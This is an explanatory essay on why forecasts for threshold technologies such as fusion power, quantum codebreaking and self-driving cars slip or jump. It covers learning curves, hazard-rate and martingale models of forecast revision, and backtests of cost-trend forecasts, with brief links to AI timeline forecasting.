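# What past forecasts of fusion, self-driving cars and quantum computing teach about threshold technologies

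## What a threshold technology is and how its forecasts are measured

A *threshold technology* delivers little of its intended value until some measure of its performance passes a critical level. Fusion power, which would make electricity by joining light atomic nuclei as the sun does, is one example. A fusion reactor has no electricity to sell until it makes more power than it uses, so a reactor that gets nine-tenths of the way there earns no more than one that gets a tenth of the way. A solar panel, by contrast, becomes a little more useful each time it gets cheaper. Self-driving cars and quantum computers (machines that calculate with quantum states, and that could break much of today's encryption if they were large and reliable enough) are also threshold technologies. Experts and companies have predicted for years when these technologies would arrive, and many of the predicted dates have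 passed or been revised. These forecasts are relevant to forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution, because such AI may also have to cross a threshold that nobody can locate in advance.

Solar panels have instead followed a *learning curve*, a regular fall in a technology's cost. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives the price of a watt of solar capacity as $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 money) and $0.82 in 2013. Learning curves come in two standard forms. Under Moore's law, a generalisation of Gordon Moore's prediction about transistors, cost falls by a constant percentage each year: cost = c × e^(−mt), where t is time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles: cost = a × X^(−w), where X is the number of units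 made so far. If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%, since 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8.

The two laws are hard to tell apart in practice. If cost falls exponentially at a rate m while production grows exponentially at a rate g, cost also follows Wright's law, with w = m/g. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond and colleagues (2017) found that cumulative production usually grows roughly exponentially, so the two laws give similar forecasts.

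Few technologies are purely one thing or the other. Solar panels were once far too expensive for the electricity grid, so they faced a threshold for that use, but they had a buyer almost from the start. Their first practical use was to power the Vanguard I satellite in 1958. *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution* (Adner and Levinthal, 2001) defines a buyer's *functionality threshold* as the lowest performance that the buyer will consider at any price. Below it the product is "junk" to that buyer, though perhaps not to another. Early photocopiers sold to firms that made master plates for offset printing, while ordinary offices found them too complicated and unreliable. When buyers' thresholds range from low to high, a technology's makers can earn money and gain experience as they improve it, and its progress looks smooth from a distance.

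Fusion has few intermediate steps. Lopes Cardozo (2019), in *Economic aspects of the deployment of fusion energy*, argued that proof of principle costs so much, and plants take so long to build, that the field cannot run an effective cycle of building, learning and building again. Cost models do include a learning curve for later plants. For example, *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) starts from the cost of the first unit and applies Wright's law to the ones that follow. That may be optimistic. After nuclear fission crossed its threshold in the 1950s, the cost of American nuclear electricity rose by a factor of two or three in Farmer and Lafond's data.

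A technology can become useful suddenly even if its performance improves gradually. Dylla (2012) recalled in *How long is the fuse on fusion?* that in 1975 the Princeton fusion laboratory got out about a trillionth of the energy needed to heat its gas, and that by 1995 researchers had improved this ratio 100 billion times. The ratio doubled about every seven months, compared with every two years for the number of transistors on a chip, but by 1995 no one had yet sold electricity from fusion. Chess programs have crossed a threshold. AI Impacts, a group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, found in *Historic trends in chess AI* that the best program's rating never jumped by more than ten years' worth of ordinary progress between 1984 and 2018. Yet in that period programs went from losing to the best human players to beating them reliably.

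Performance itself sometimes jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) looked at 37 technological trends and found ten events that each added more progress than a century at the earlier pace would have. Grace's team was searching for such events, so the count can't be used to estimate how often they occur, but it does show that measured progress is not always gradual.

### Where the critical level comes from

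Forecasters of fusion, quantum computing and driverless cars face different problems, because the critical level has a different origin in each case.

Fusion power will cross its threshold when a plant puts out more electricity than it takes in. Researchers track progress with the *fusion gain*, Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into the fuel. John Lawson, who worked out the original criteria for a useful reactor, arrived at a gain of 2, as Wurzel and Hsu (2025) note in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. A real plant may need more than that, depending on its losses. Physics sets the gain a given design needs, so engineers can calculate it, but they can't calculate which design will work. The only machine to have passed Q = 1 so far, the National Ignition Facility in California, uses lasers. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that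 expects to be next, is using magnets, as Shankland (2026) explains on its blog in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*.

Researchers calculate the level of performance that quantum computing must reach, and their estimates keep changing. For the best-known application, the milestone is a *codebreaking quantum computer*, one able to factor a 2048-bit RSA number, the kind that protects much private communication. Its hardware units, called *physical qubits*, make errors, so engineers combine many of them into each reliable *logical qubit*. A *requirement estimate* is a calculation of how much performance or hardware a milestone needs, rather than how much exists. In 2021, Gidney and Ekerå estimated that the machine would need 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to below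 one million, a reduction that did not depend on anyone building a better machine.

Part of that drop came from a new method that factors an n-bit number with little more than n/2 logical qubits. Researchers had widely assumed that at least n were needed, because the arithmetic seemed to require a register that long. The estimate also depends on the assumed hardware. Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, estimate half a million qubits for a machine made of linked modules of atoms. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used a search driven by a large language model to cut the number of resource-intensive elementary operations to under a billion, compared with at least four billion in Gidney's designs.

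Driverless cars reach the threshold when they can carry people with nobody at the wheel, safely enough that regulators allow it and the public tolerates it. Adner and Levinthal point out that functionality thresholds depend partly on the task itself and partly on outside factors, including regulation. In their example, power producers needed cleaner plants in California than in North Dakota. The threshold for driverless cars can't be calculated. People decide how much safer than a human driver a car must be, and on which roads, as they gain experience with the cars, and a bad accident can change their minds.

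A fusion forecaster can get the target right and still misjudge how quickly it will be reached. A quantum computing forecaster has to predict both how large the machines will be and how large they need to be. Even a perfect forecast of the machines' size would give the wrong date if the size needed fell twentyfold. A forecaster of driverless cars has to predict what other people will accept.

### How to measure a moving forecast

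A *forecast arrival date* is the calendar year in which a forecaster expects a stated milestone. The *years-away figure* is that date minus the year in which the forecaster gave it. Old jokes about fusion are about the years-away figure: it is always thirty. The *slip rate* describes how the date moves. If a forecaster gives the date D₁ in year t₁ and the date D₂ in year t₂, then

slip rate = (D₂ − D₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

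Suppose an expert in 2010 expects a certain machine to arrive in 2040. The table gives the slip rate for several forecasts the expert might make in 2020.

| Date given in 2020 | Slip rate | Years-away figure in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | −0.5 | 15 |
| 2040 | 0 | 20 |
| 2045 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 2050 | 1 | 30 |
| 2060 | 2 | 40 |

A slip rate of 0 means the forecast date is stable, and a negative rate means it moves earlier. At a slip rate of 1, the machine is forecast to be as far off in 2020 as it was in 2010, as in the joke that it is "always N years away". Between 0 and 1, the date recedes more slowly than time passes, so the number of years away still shrinks, by one minus the slip rate each year. If an expert in 2010 says the machine is thirty years away and the date keeps slipping at 0.5, the forecast will reach zero years after sixty years, in 2070. This is only an extrapolation, but it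 shows that a persistent slip need not mean the machine will never arrive.

Slip rates above 1 may also occur. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) looked back on sixty years in plasma physics and recalled that the reactor was ten years away when the fusion programmes were ten years old, and twenty years away when they were twenty years old. The expected date had therefore slipped twenty years in a decade, a rate of 2. Published estimates are a better guide than this one physicist's recollection, which comes from a letter intended to improve on a joke.

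Project managers have long charted the same quantity in a milestone trend analysis. As microTOOL's *What is a Milestone Trend Analysis?* describes it, the horizontal axis shows the date of each report and the vertical axis shows the completion date given in that report. The slope of the resulting line is the slip rate, so a flat line means the plan is holding and a rising line means delay. The project finishes when the line meets the diagonal on which the forecast date equals the reporting date. A line with a slope of 1 is parallel to that diagonal and never meets it.

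A ten-year slip rate doesn't show whether a forecast moved steadily or all at once. An expert who said 2040 every year until 2019 and then said 2050 in 2020 has the same ten-year slip rate as one who added a year every year. The first expert's forecast made a *jump*, a large change in the forecast arrival date, in either direction, within about a year. A forecast can jump without a leap in the technology. An expert may move a date by a decade because of a new calculation or a new budget, while performance continues as before.

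Old forecasts are especially hard to score when they depended on funding. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Paz-Soldan blames the joke that fusion is always thirty years away on funding, which collapsed when energy prices fell in the late 1980s and stayed low for twenty years. Paz-Soldan directs a fusion research centre and has an interest in that explanation, but a forecast of thirty years with funding has not failed if the funding never came. Forecasts from different groups of people are also hard to compare, because the average date can move even if no individual has changed their mind.

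### Which milestone

These measures are meaningless until the milestone is defined. The Tasmanian Government's *Developing a Milestone History Monitor Fact Sheet* compares a milestone to a toggle switch because it is either completed or not. "Fusion power" and "self-driving cars" are too broad to be milestones in this sense, because each covers a first demonstration, a first sale and widespread use, which can be decades apart.

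Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, dated the stages for thirteen technologies. They defined invention as the first laboratory-scale test, market introduction as the first commercial product or the first commercial plant on the grid, and widespread use as the year when the number in use, or the installed capacity, first reached 20% of its peak.

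| Technology and market | Laboratory test | First commercial use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 |
| Grid solar power, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 |
| Cars, United States | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 |

The median time from laboratory to widespread use was 32 years, and 43 years for the four ways of generating electricity. These numbers depend partly on choices made by Gross and colleagues, who found no agreed definition of widespread use in the literature and chose the 20% threshold themselves. They date the market introduction of the car to Ford's Model T, and that of solar power to the German grid, 33 years after Vanguard I. They also picked only technologies that succeeded, so the table doesn't show how long a failed technology can remain between two columns. Still, no reasonable redefinition would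 close gaps of this size. If a forecaster meant the first column and a reader understood the third, they could disagree by half a century without either being wrong about the technology.

Fusion now shows such a gap. The National Ignition Facility passed Q = 1 in December 2022 and had reached 4.13 by April 2025, according to Wurzel and Hsu. That ratio counts the laser energy but not the electricity needed to run the lasers. The physicist Arianna Gleason told Gizmodo for *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* (2026) that the facility fires one to three times a day, while a power plant would need about ten shots a second. A forecast from the year 2000 of "fusion breakeven in 2022" would have been exactly right, but a forecast of fusion electricity on sale in 2022 would have been wrong, and its error grows each year that none is sold.

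A company can also change a milestone while keeping its date. Helion, an American fusion company, used to say that its first commercial plant would start producing electricity by 2028. In *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, Neuhauser (2026) reported that the company now promises "initial operations" in 2028 on its website, without defining them, and that an executive had said full power would come no earlier than 2029 or 2030. For its previous machine, Helion had replaced the goal of "net electricity", once due as soon as 2024, with "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires only that some fusion energy be converted to electricity. Helion explained this change by saying that the industry had never defined net electricity well. Comparing only the dates for the commercial plant would give a slip rate of 0, because both are 2028.

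Once the milestone is fixed, we can ask whether the way its forecasts changed over time helped predict when it would be reached. Experts might repeat a date for twenty years because of real knowledge or out of habit. A date that recedes by a year every year might mean that a field is stuck, as people assume when they joke that fusion is always thirty years away. But Turchi remembers people telling the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, and hundreds of spacecraft now fly with electric thrusters.

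## How a well-reasoned arrival forecast should move

A forecast can be reasonable even if its predicted date moves a year later every year. Suppose a technology depends on one breakthrough, and the chance that it happens in the coming year, given that it hasn't happened yet, is always 1 in 30. This chance is called the *hazard rate*. The average wait is then 30 years, and after ten years without the breakthrough, the average remaining wait is still 30 years. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) calls this kind of waiting time memoryless and gives the decay of a radioactive particle as an example. A forecaster who knows the hazard rate will say "thirty years away" every year until the breakthrough happens, which is a slip rate of exactly 1.

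This looks like an obvious mistake. If the forecaster expects to say 2031 next year, why say 2030 now? The answer is that they may never get to say 2031. Suppose it is 2000 and the forecast is 2030. In 29 cases out of 30, 2001 comes without a breakthrough and the forecast moves one year later. In the remaining case the breakthrough has happened by 2001, which is 29 years earlier than forecast. The average change is

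(29/30 × 1) − (1/30 × 29) = 0.

So the expected date should not change on average, even though it will almost certainly be later next year. In general, a good forecast today equals the average of the forecasts it might turn into, weighted by their probabilities. Probability theorists call a series of forecasts with this property a martingale. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) explains that the revisions in such a series average zero and are uncorrelated with one another.

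This condition requires only that the average expected change be zero, though people often read more into it. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who was puzzled by a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that fell almost every day. If a stock did that for twenty days, Alexander pointed out, someone would bet against it and the fall would stop. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, replies that the average change can still be zero, because many small moves one way can balance a rare large move the other way. With our hazard rate, the chance of a breakthrough within ten years is 28%. If none has happened after a year, the chance for the remaining nine years is 26%. It keeps falling to zero at the deadline unless the breakthrough happens first, which raises it to 100%.

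The small slips and final leaps balance only if we include technologies that have arrived. A collection of old forecasts for technologies that still haven't arrived will contain the slips but none of the leaps, so it will look biased even if every forecast in it was sound.

Whether a well-reasoned forecast drifts also depends on which number the forecaster reports, because the no-drift condition applies to the mean. If a technology has a constant 1-in-30 chance of arriving each year, the mean wait is 30 years, the median is about 21, and the most likely single year is the next one. Each year, the median date moves a year later if the technology doesn't arrive and about 20 years earlier if it does, so it slips by 0.3 years on average. A survey that reports medians could therefore show some drift even if no one has made a mistake.

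These numbers can be far apart in real forecasts too. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, describes the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050. Two people quoting different years from this same distribution can seem to disagree.

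### How long "always thirty years" stays believable

Under a constant hazard, a forecaster can reasonably keep moving the expected date back, but not forever. If the average wait is N years, the chance of waiting more than T years is e^(−T/N). For N = 30 and T = 70, this is about 10%, so a 70-year wait is evidence against a hazard of 1/30 per year, though not overwhelming evidence. Shorter forecasts become implausible sooner. If an engineer says "two years away" for ten years running, the chance of such a long wait, if that forecast were right, is e^(−5), or 0.7%. For "thirty years away", the chance of waiting more than ten years is 72%, so the wait is almost no evidence against the forecast.

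A sensible forecaster would also revise their estimate of the hazard rate as the wait continues. Suppose they initially think that rates of 1/30 and 1/100 per year are equally likely. After 70 years without success, the slower rate is about five times as likely as the faster one, because the chance of waiting that long is 50% under the slower rate and 10% under the faster one. The forecaster's average remaining wait has risen from 65 years to 89. Sound reasoning has therefore moved the forecast date back by about 1.3 years for each year that passed.

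A constant hazard means that a field isn't getting closer to success, so this excuse only fits a field where each year's work either succeeds or teaches nothing about how near success is. Most programmes claim to be getting closer. If a technology needs three breakthroughs in a row, each with an average wait of ten years, the forecast should start at thirty years and drop to twenty and then to ten as the first two happen. If it is still thirty after two breakthroughs, either the remaining one has turned out to be harder than people thought or they have discovered more steps. That can happen once by bad luck, but if it happens after every step, forecasters should add time for steps they haven't thought of.

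### When the timescale is unknown

Forecasters of a new technology rarely have even two candidate hazard rates to choose between. Ord considers a constant hazard that is equally likely to take any value from zero to some maximum K. Averaged over those values, the chance of waiting at least t years is (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt), which soon becomes close to 1/(Kt). Dividing the chance for a longer time t′ by the chance for t shows that, after t years of waiting, the chance of waiting beyond t′ is about t/t′.

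The median remaining wait then equals the time already spent, since t/t′ is one half when t′ = 2t. The mean is infinite because very low hazard rates are still possible, so the median is the number to use here. The table compares this rule with a known hazard rate of 1/30.

| Years waited so far | Median remaining wait | Chance of arrival within 30 more years | Same chance if the hazard is known to be 1/30 |
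|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 years | 75% | 63% |
| 30 | 30 years | 50% | 63% |
| 70 | 70 years | 30% | 63% |

In this model, the forecaster learns from each failure that the high hazard rates were probably wrong. The median date therefore moves two years later for every year that passes, a slip rate of 2, even though the technology isn't getting any harder.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, reach the same formula starting from Laplace's rule, which says that after n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(n + 2). But waiting doesn't divide naturally into tries, and the rule's answer depends on how long a try is. After ten years without an earthquake, the rule gives a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also have none if a try is a decade, and 11/21 if a try is a year. As the tries get shorter, the chance approaches 1/2,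 which is what t/t′ gives.

The fusion forecasts that Turchi remembered fit this rule. In the letter, published in *Physics Today*, Turchi called fusion a problem where "the only time scale is the elapsed time". The fit doesn't show that the forecasters were rational. Turchi was recalling briefings and promises, and suggested that optimism and enthusiasm can drive predictions more than hard facts until a technology leaves its exploratory stage. Someone who applied the t/t′ rule after twenty years would have given a median of twenty more years with an 80% range from 2 to 180, while a promise of a reactor in twenty years includes no such range.

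We also can't tell from one long wait which model is right. If people had already pursued a technology for ten years, the chance that they would still be waiting in year 70 is 14% (10/70) under the unknown timescale and 13.5% (e^(−2)) under a constant hazard of 1/30 per year. The two models fit the record about equally well, but the probabilities they give for arrival in the next thirty years differ by about a factor of two.

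The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott applied the t/t′ rule to everything from Broadway plays to the human species, arguing that we probably aren't observing them at a special moment. In *Predicting future duration from present age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2008) shows that this argument works only for something whose age you don't know. Once you know the age, you can only rule out shorter lifespans and rescale your earlier beliefs about the rest. The rule follows only if those beliefs contained no timescale. In 1999 Caves found six dogs more than ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. The rule gave each dog an even chance, and Caves offered two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

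Technologies also have timescales, such as the time it takes to build a test machine and learn from it. Turchi makes this point about electric rocket engines, whose makers could test often and get quick results, so they had a measure of progress besides elapsed time. The rule is especially poor for young fields. Two years into a new line of research, it gives an even chance of success within two more years, and Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when there is good reason to expect a long wait. It also fails in the other direction, giving too long a wait, when the forecaster has grounds for a minimum yearly chance of success. If that minimum is 1%, the average remaining wait can't exceed 100 years, however long the wait has been.

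### Searching through possible designs

None of these models includes the possibility that the technology is impossible. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied a comparable puzzle, a search for something that may not be there. You are looking for a letter, and there is an 80% chance that your assistant put it in your desk, which has eight equally likely drawers. As you open them one by one and find nothing, how should your beliefs about where the letter is change?

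The problem is easy to solve if you imagine ten drawers, two of them locked, with the letter equally likely to be in any of the ten. After you open i drawers and find them empty, 10 − i remain, and you can open 8 − i of them. The chance that the letter is in the desk is therefore (8 − i)/(10 − i), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 1/(10 − i). In the last column of the table, each drawer is assumed to take a year to open.

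| Empty drawers so far | Chance the letter is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer | Average year of finding it, if it is in the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 78% | 11% | 5 |
| 4 | 67% | 17% | 6.5 |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 8 |

Each failure makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, but eventual success less likely. If the drawers were reactor designs, an engineer who says "we have never been closer" and a critic who says "this looks less and less likely to work" could both be right. The date in the last column slips by half a year each year, so the estimated wait shrinks from 4.5 years to 1. Over the same period, the chance that the letter isn't in any of the drawers rises from 20% to 67%. A survey that asks experts only *when* a technology will arrive would pick up the shrinking wait but miss the growing chance that the technology never arrives.

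People find this hard. Falk and her colleagues gave versions of the puzzle to 61 students, and only 12 saw that one chance rises while the other falls. None got the numbers right. In about two-thirds of the answers, students kept one of the two starting chances fixed, insisting for example that the letter was 80% likely to be in the desk no matter how many drawers were empty. Drawing the two locked drawers helped, and 18 of 54 people in a later group solved that version. But none of them solved the same problem when it was then presented as waiting for a bus that might have stopped running. These were students rather than technology experts, but waiting for a technology is more like the bus problem than the desk problem.

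The puzzle also helps explain why research programmes last so long. If the first drawer was worth opening at a 10% chance, the fifth is worth opening at 17%, provided it takes no more effort. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, prove something similar for a researcher who can choose between different projects, at most one of which will work. If the search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until it succeeds, which may never happen. So a field can still have funding after decades even if its funders don't think success is likely.

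The chance for the next drawer rises because the drawers are equally likely, but engineers usually try their best idea first. Suppose four designs have chances of 40%, 20%, 10% and 10%, with a 20% chance that none of them works. After one failure the next design has a 33% chance, and after two failures 25%. The chance that the next design works and the chance that any remaining design works both fall at first.

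### When the requirement is uncertain

In quantum computing the target moves as well as the hardware. Suppose that a machine's capacity doubles every d years and that the milestone needs G times the present capacity. The wait is then

d × log₂(G) years.

If capacity doubles every two years and the gap is a factor of 1,000, closing it takes ten doublings, or 20 years. If a better algorithm then cuts the estimated requirement tenfold, the gap falls to a factor of 100 and the wait to 13.3 years. The forecast date moves almost seven years closer without any increase in capacity.

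The size of the jump doesn't depend on how far away the milestone was. If hardware capacity doubles every two years, a tenfold cut saves 6.6 years whether the original wait was 20 years or 60. The jump does depend on how fast the hardware improves. If capacity doubles every four years, the same cut saves 13 years. A twentyfold cut, like the one in Gidney's 2025 estimate for codebreaking, would save almost nine years at the two-year pace.

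A jump like this doesn't indicate bad forecasting if the discovery was a surprise, but if it was expected, the forecast should already have moved. Suppose researchers think there is an even chance that next year's work will cut the requirement tenfold. A good forecaster will say 16.6 years, halfway between 20 and 13.3, then move the date 3.3 years earlier or later when the result is known. Or suppose the requirement has been falling tenfold every decade and there is good reason to expect this to continue. The gap then closes from both sides, and the right answer is 12 years. Someone who instead treats each new requirement as final will start at 20 years and repeatedly move the date earlier, which is also a predictable drift.

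The hardware side can produce the opposite error. If a forecaster assumes that capacity doubles every two years when it really takes three, the forecast date slips by four months every year. After a few years, the forecaster has the data to correct the assumption and is responsible for any further slippage.

### Testing for mistakes

Depending on the assumptions, a careful forecaster could produce a slip rate of a half, one or two, or a sudden jump of seven years. It would be useful to have a test that doesn't require knowing which assumptions are right.

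*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a test of whether a forecast moves by the right amount. It applies to forecasts that give the probability p of a yes-or-no event, such as "a fusion plant will sell electricity by 2040". Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. For a rational forecaster, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty. Forecasters who keep changing p without becoming any surer are moving it too much.

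For example, before two coin tosses, the chance that both land heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

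When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found that the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Prices in a large sports betting market passed the test. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found that ordinary people's beliefs about their own wages moved about five times as much as the fall in uncertainty justified. One reason for excess movement may be that people overreact to weak evidence while underreacting to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found this pattern in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If technology forecasters do the same, they will move their dates too far after a routine press release and not far enough after a real breakthrough.

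The test is weak when there is only one series of forecasts, as is usual for a technology. It can catch a forecaster who moves too much, but only after many large swings. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational person has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69, which would take eleven swings between 25% and 75%. They suspect that the true limit is about 1.31, or six such swings.

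The test can't identify a forecaster who moves too little. Take the ten-year deadline again, with a hazard of 1/30 and a starting chance of 28%. Usually the breakthrough doesn't happen, and the forecast falls to zero in small yearly steps. The total movement is then 0.008, while the uncertainty removed is 0.20, twenty-five times as much. The forecaster seems to have moved far too little, even though every forecast was correct. The rest of the expected movement comes from the 28% of cases in which the breakthrough happens and the forecast jumps to 100%.

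The test also needs probabilities, and most technology forecasts are bare dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could be the likely result of rational updating in some situation, so to judge the movements you need to know how uncertain the forecaster was. If the forecaster states a spread, the squared movements of the expected date should add up, on average, to the initial variance. For our yearly hazard of 1/30, that variance is 870. On average, 29 one-year slips contribute 29 and a final jump of 29 years contributes 841. About 97% of the expected squared movement therefore comes in the year of arrival, and a series that ends earlier misses it.

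Finally, the test is designed to detect forecasts that drift back towards 50%. People complain that fusion forecasts drift steadily towards one outcome, and the test's inventors say other tests are better at detecting that.

The more direct approach is to collect many forecasts and check whether anyone could have predicted the revisions. Suppose an institute said "thirty years away" about thirty unrelated technologies. If it had the hazard rates right, we would expect eight or nine of them to have arrived ten years later. The chance that none had arrived would be about 1 in 22,000, too small for bad luck to be a plausible explanation. For one technology, the same ten years of slippage would not show that the forecast was wrong. The collection has to include the technologies that did arrive, for the reason given earlier, and likewise the deadlines that were met. It also has to include forecasts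 whose outcome is still unknown, because dropping them would keep the early arrivals and lose the late ones.

Having other forecasts drift towards yours doesn't prove skill either. Lewis imagines ten events that each have a 90% chance of happening. One forecaster gives each event 99%, while the others give 90%. Nine of the events happen, and in those cases the other forecasts gradually rise towards 99%. Yet the overconfident forecaster scores worse, with 0.196 against 0.180 on a standard measure where lower is better. Similarly, someone who predicts every year that fusion will never work will look right until fusion works.

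Mistakes also show in a forecaster's ranges. If a forecaster gives 80% ranges, about one outcome in five should fall outside them. If the ranges are accurate and the forecasts are independent, the chance of missing six out of ten is only 0.6%, so that many misses are strong evidence of overconfidence, whatever model the forecaster used. A range counts as a miss as soon as its last year passes without an arrival, so we don't have to wait for the technology. Ranges also limit how far a forecaster can use the constant-hazard model to excuse a late arrival. With an average wait of 30 years, the model's 80% range runs from 3 to 69 years. Programme leaders who said "thirty years, give or take five" and were still waiting after forty can't claim they meant a range that wide.

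## Backtests of technologies with smooth learning curves

Researchers can test a forecasting rule more thoroughly than they can test a human forecaster, because they can apply the rule to the past. In a *hindcast*, they pick an earlier year, make a forecast using only the data available by then, and compare it with what happened. Learning curves suit this test because they are simple rules and many technologies have long records of yearly costs.

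### Costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond turned Moore's law into a forecast with a margin of error. Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost. In their model,

y this year = y last year + μ + noise,

where μ is the average yearly change (negative if the technology is getting cheaper) and the noise is random, with a standard deviation of K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. If costs instead scattered around a fixed trend line, an unusually expensive year would have no lasting effect. In a random walk it raises all later costs, so the forecast starts from the latest cost and falls from there at the average past rate.

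The forecast can go wrong because the yearly noise accumulates and because the forecaster has only an estimate of μ. If the record contains m yearly changes and the forecast looks τ years ahead, the variance of the error in y is

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term is the accumulated noise, and the second is the error in the estimated slope. The slope is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m, and any error in it grows in proportion to the number of years ahead. A forecast 20 years ahead has a typical error of 10K when it is based on five past changes and 5.7K when it is based on 33. The slope becomes the larger source of error once the forecast period is longer than the record.

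Farmer and Lafond backtested cost forecasts for 53 technologies, including beer, transistors and dozens of industrial chemicals. Costs had fallen by about 1% a year for carbon black and 57% a year for DNA sequencing. For every possible starting year, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes and forecast the cost in each later year, up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by an estimate of that technology's volatility, K, to pool steady technologies with erratic ones.

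The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the noise cancels out less than the simple model assumes. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this clustering and set it to 0.63, the value that best matched the errors. The improved fit is therefore not an independent test, although a single value had to fit 20 different horizons. The average they measured directly from the individual technologies was only about 0.25, so the higher value may be compensating for something else, such as changes in the underlying trends.

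Longer records gave better forecasts, as expected if the trends are stable. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to predict slightly faster progress than occurred, but few records were long enough to test this well.

For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond started from the 2013 price of $0.82 a watt, with μ = −0.10, K = 0.15 and 33 past price changes. Their method gives a median price of about $0.15 in 2030, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.20. It gives a 5% chance that panels will cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Without the allowance for clustering, that chance would have been about 1%.

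### Adding production

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond and colleagues did the same for Wright's law, which relates cost to the total number of units made so far. In their model, the yearly change in log cost is −w times the yearly change in log cumulative production, plus noise. The variance of the forecast error is

σ² × (τ + S²/Q),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, S is the total growth in log cumulative production over the forecast period, and Q is the sum of the squares of its past yearly growth. If cumulative production always grows at the same rate r, then S = τr and Q = mr², and the formula becomes the one for Moore's law.

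Lafond's team tested both laws on 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, and it still did only slightly better than Moore's law. The two laws differ only when cumulative production grows unevenly, which is unusual because a running total smooths out booms and slumps. If production grows by 10% a year on average, the yearly growth of cumulative production has only about 5% of the variance of the yearly growth of production. For solar panels, the two laws gave nearly the same yearly fall in log cost, 0.1209 for Wright's law and 0.1213 for Moore's law.

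*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), an earlier backtest, reached a similar result. It compared six proposed laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law made the best forecasts, though Farmer and Lafond describe the top two laws as roughly tied.

The choice matters more when someone plans to change the rate of production. If making more units causes costs to fall, a government can make a technology cheap sooner by buying it in bulk while it is still expensive. Lafond and colleagues stress that although the correlation between production and cost is well established, it has not been shown that higher production causes lower costs. Falling prices also lead people to buy more. Wright's law also can't be applied to a technology that nobody can sell yet, because there are no production figures to use.

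### Trend lines against experts

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested whether experts predict the costs of six energy technologies better than trend lines do. Experts might do better because they know things a trend line leaves out, such as plans for a new factory or an unpublished result. The paper compared forecasts from formal surveys of experts with forecasts from four methods based on Moore's and Wright's laws, which used only data from before the forecast date. It checked both sets against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecasts.

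The models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, a climate research centre linked to the study. In forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, which suggests the experts were overconfident.

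Both methods were too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and social and market forces. If so, the six results are far from independent, and they may reflect conditions in energy in the 2010s more than the accuracy of trend lines in general. Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts, which covered a wider mix of technologies, were slightly too optimistic.

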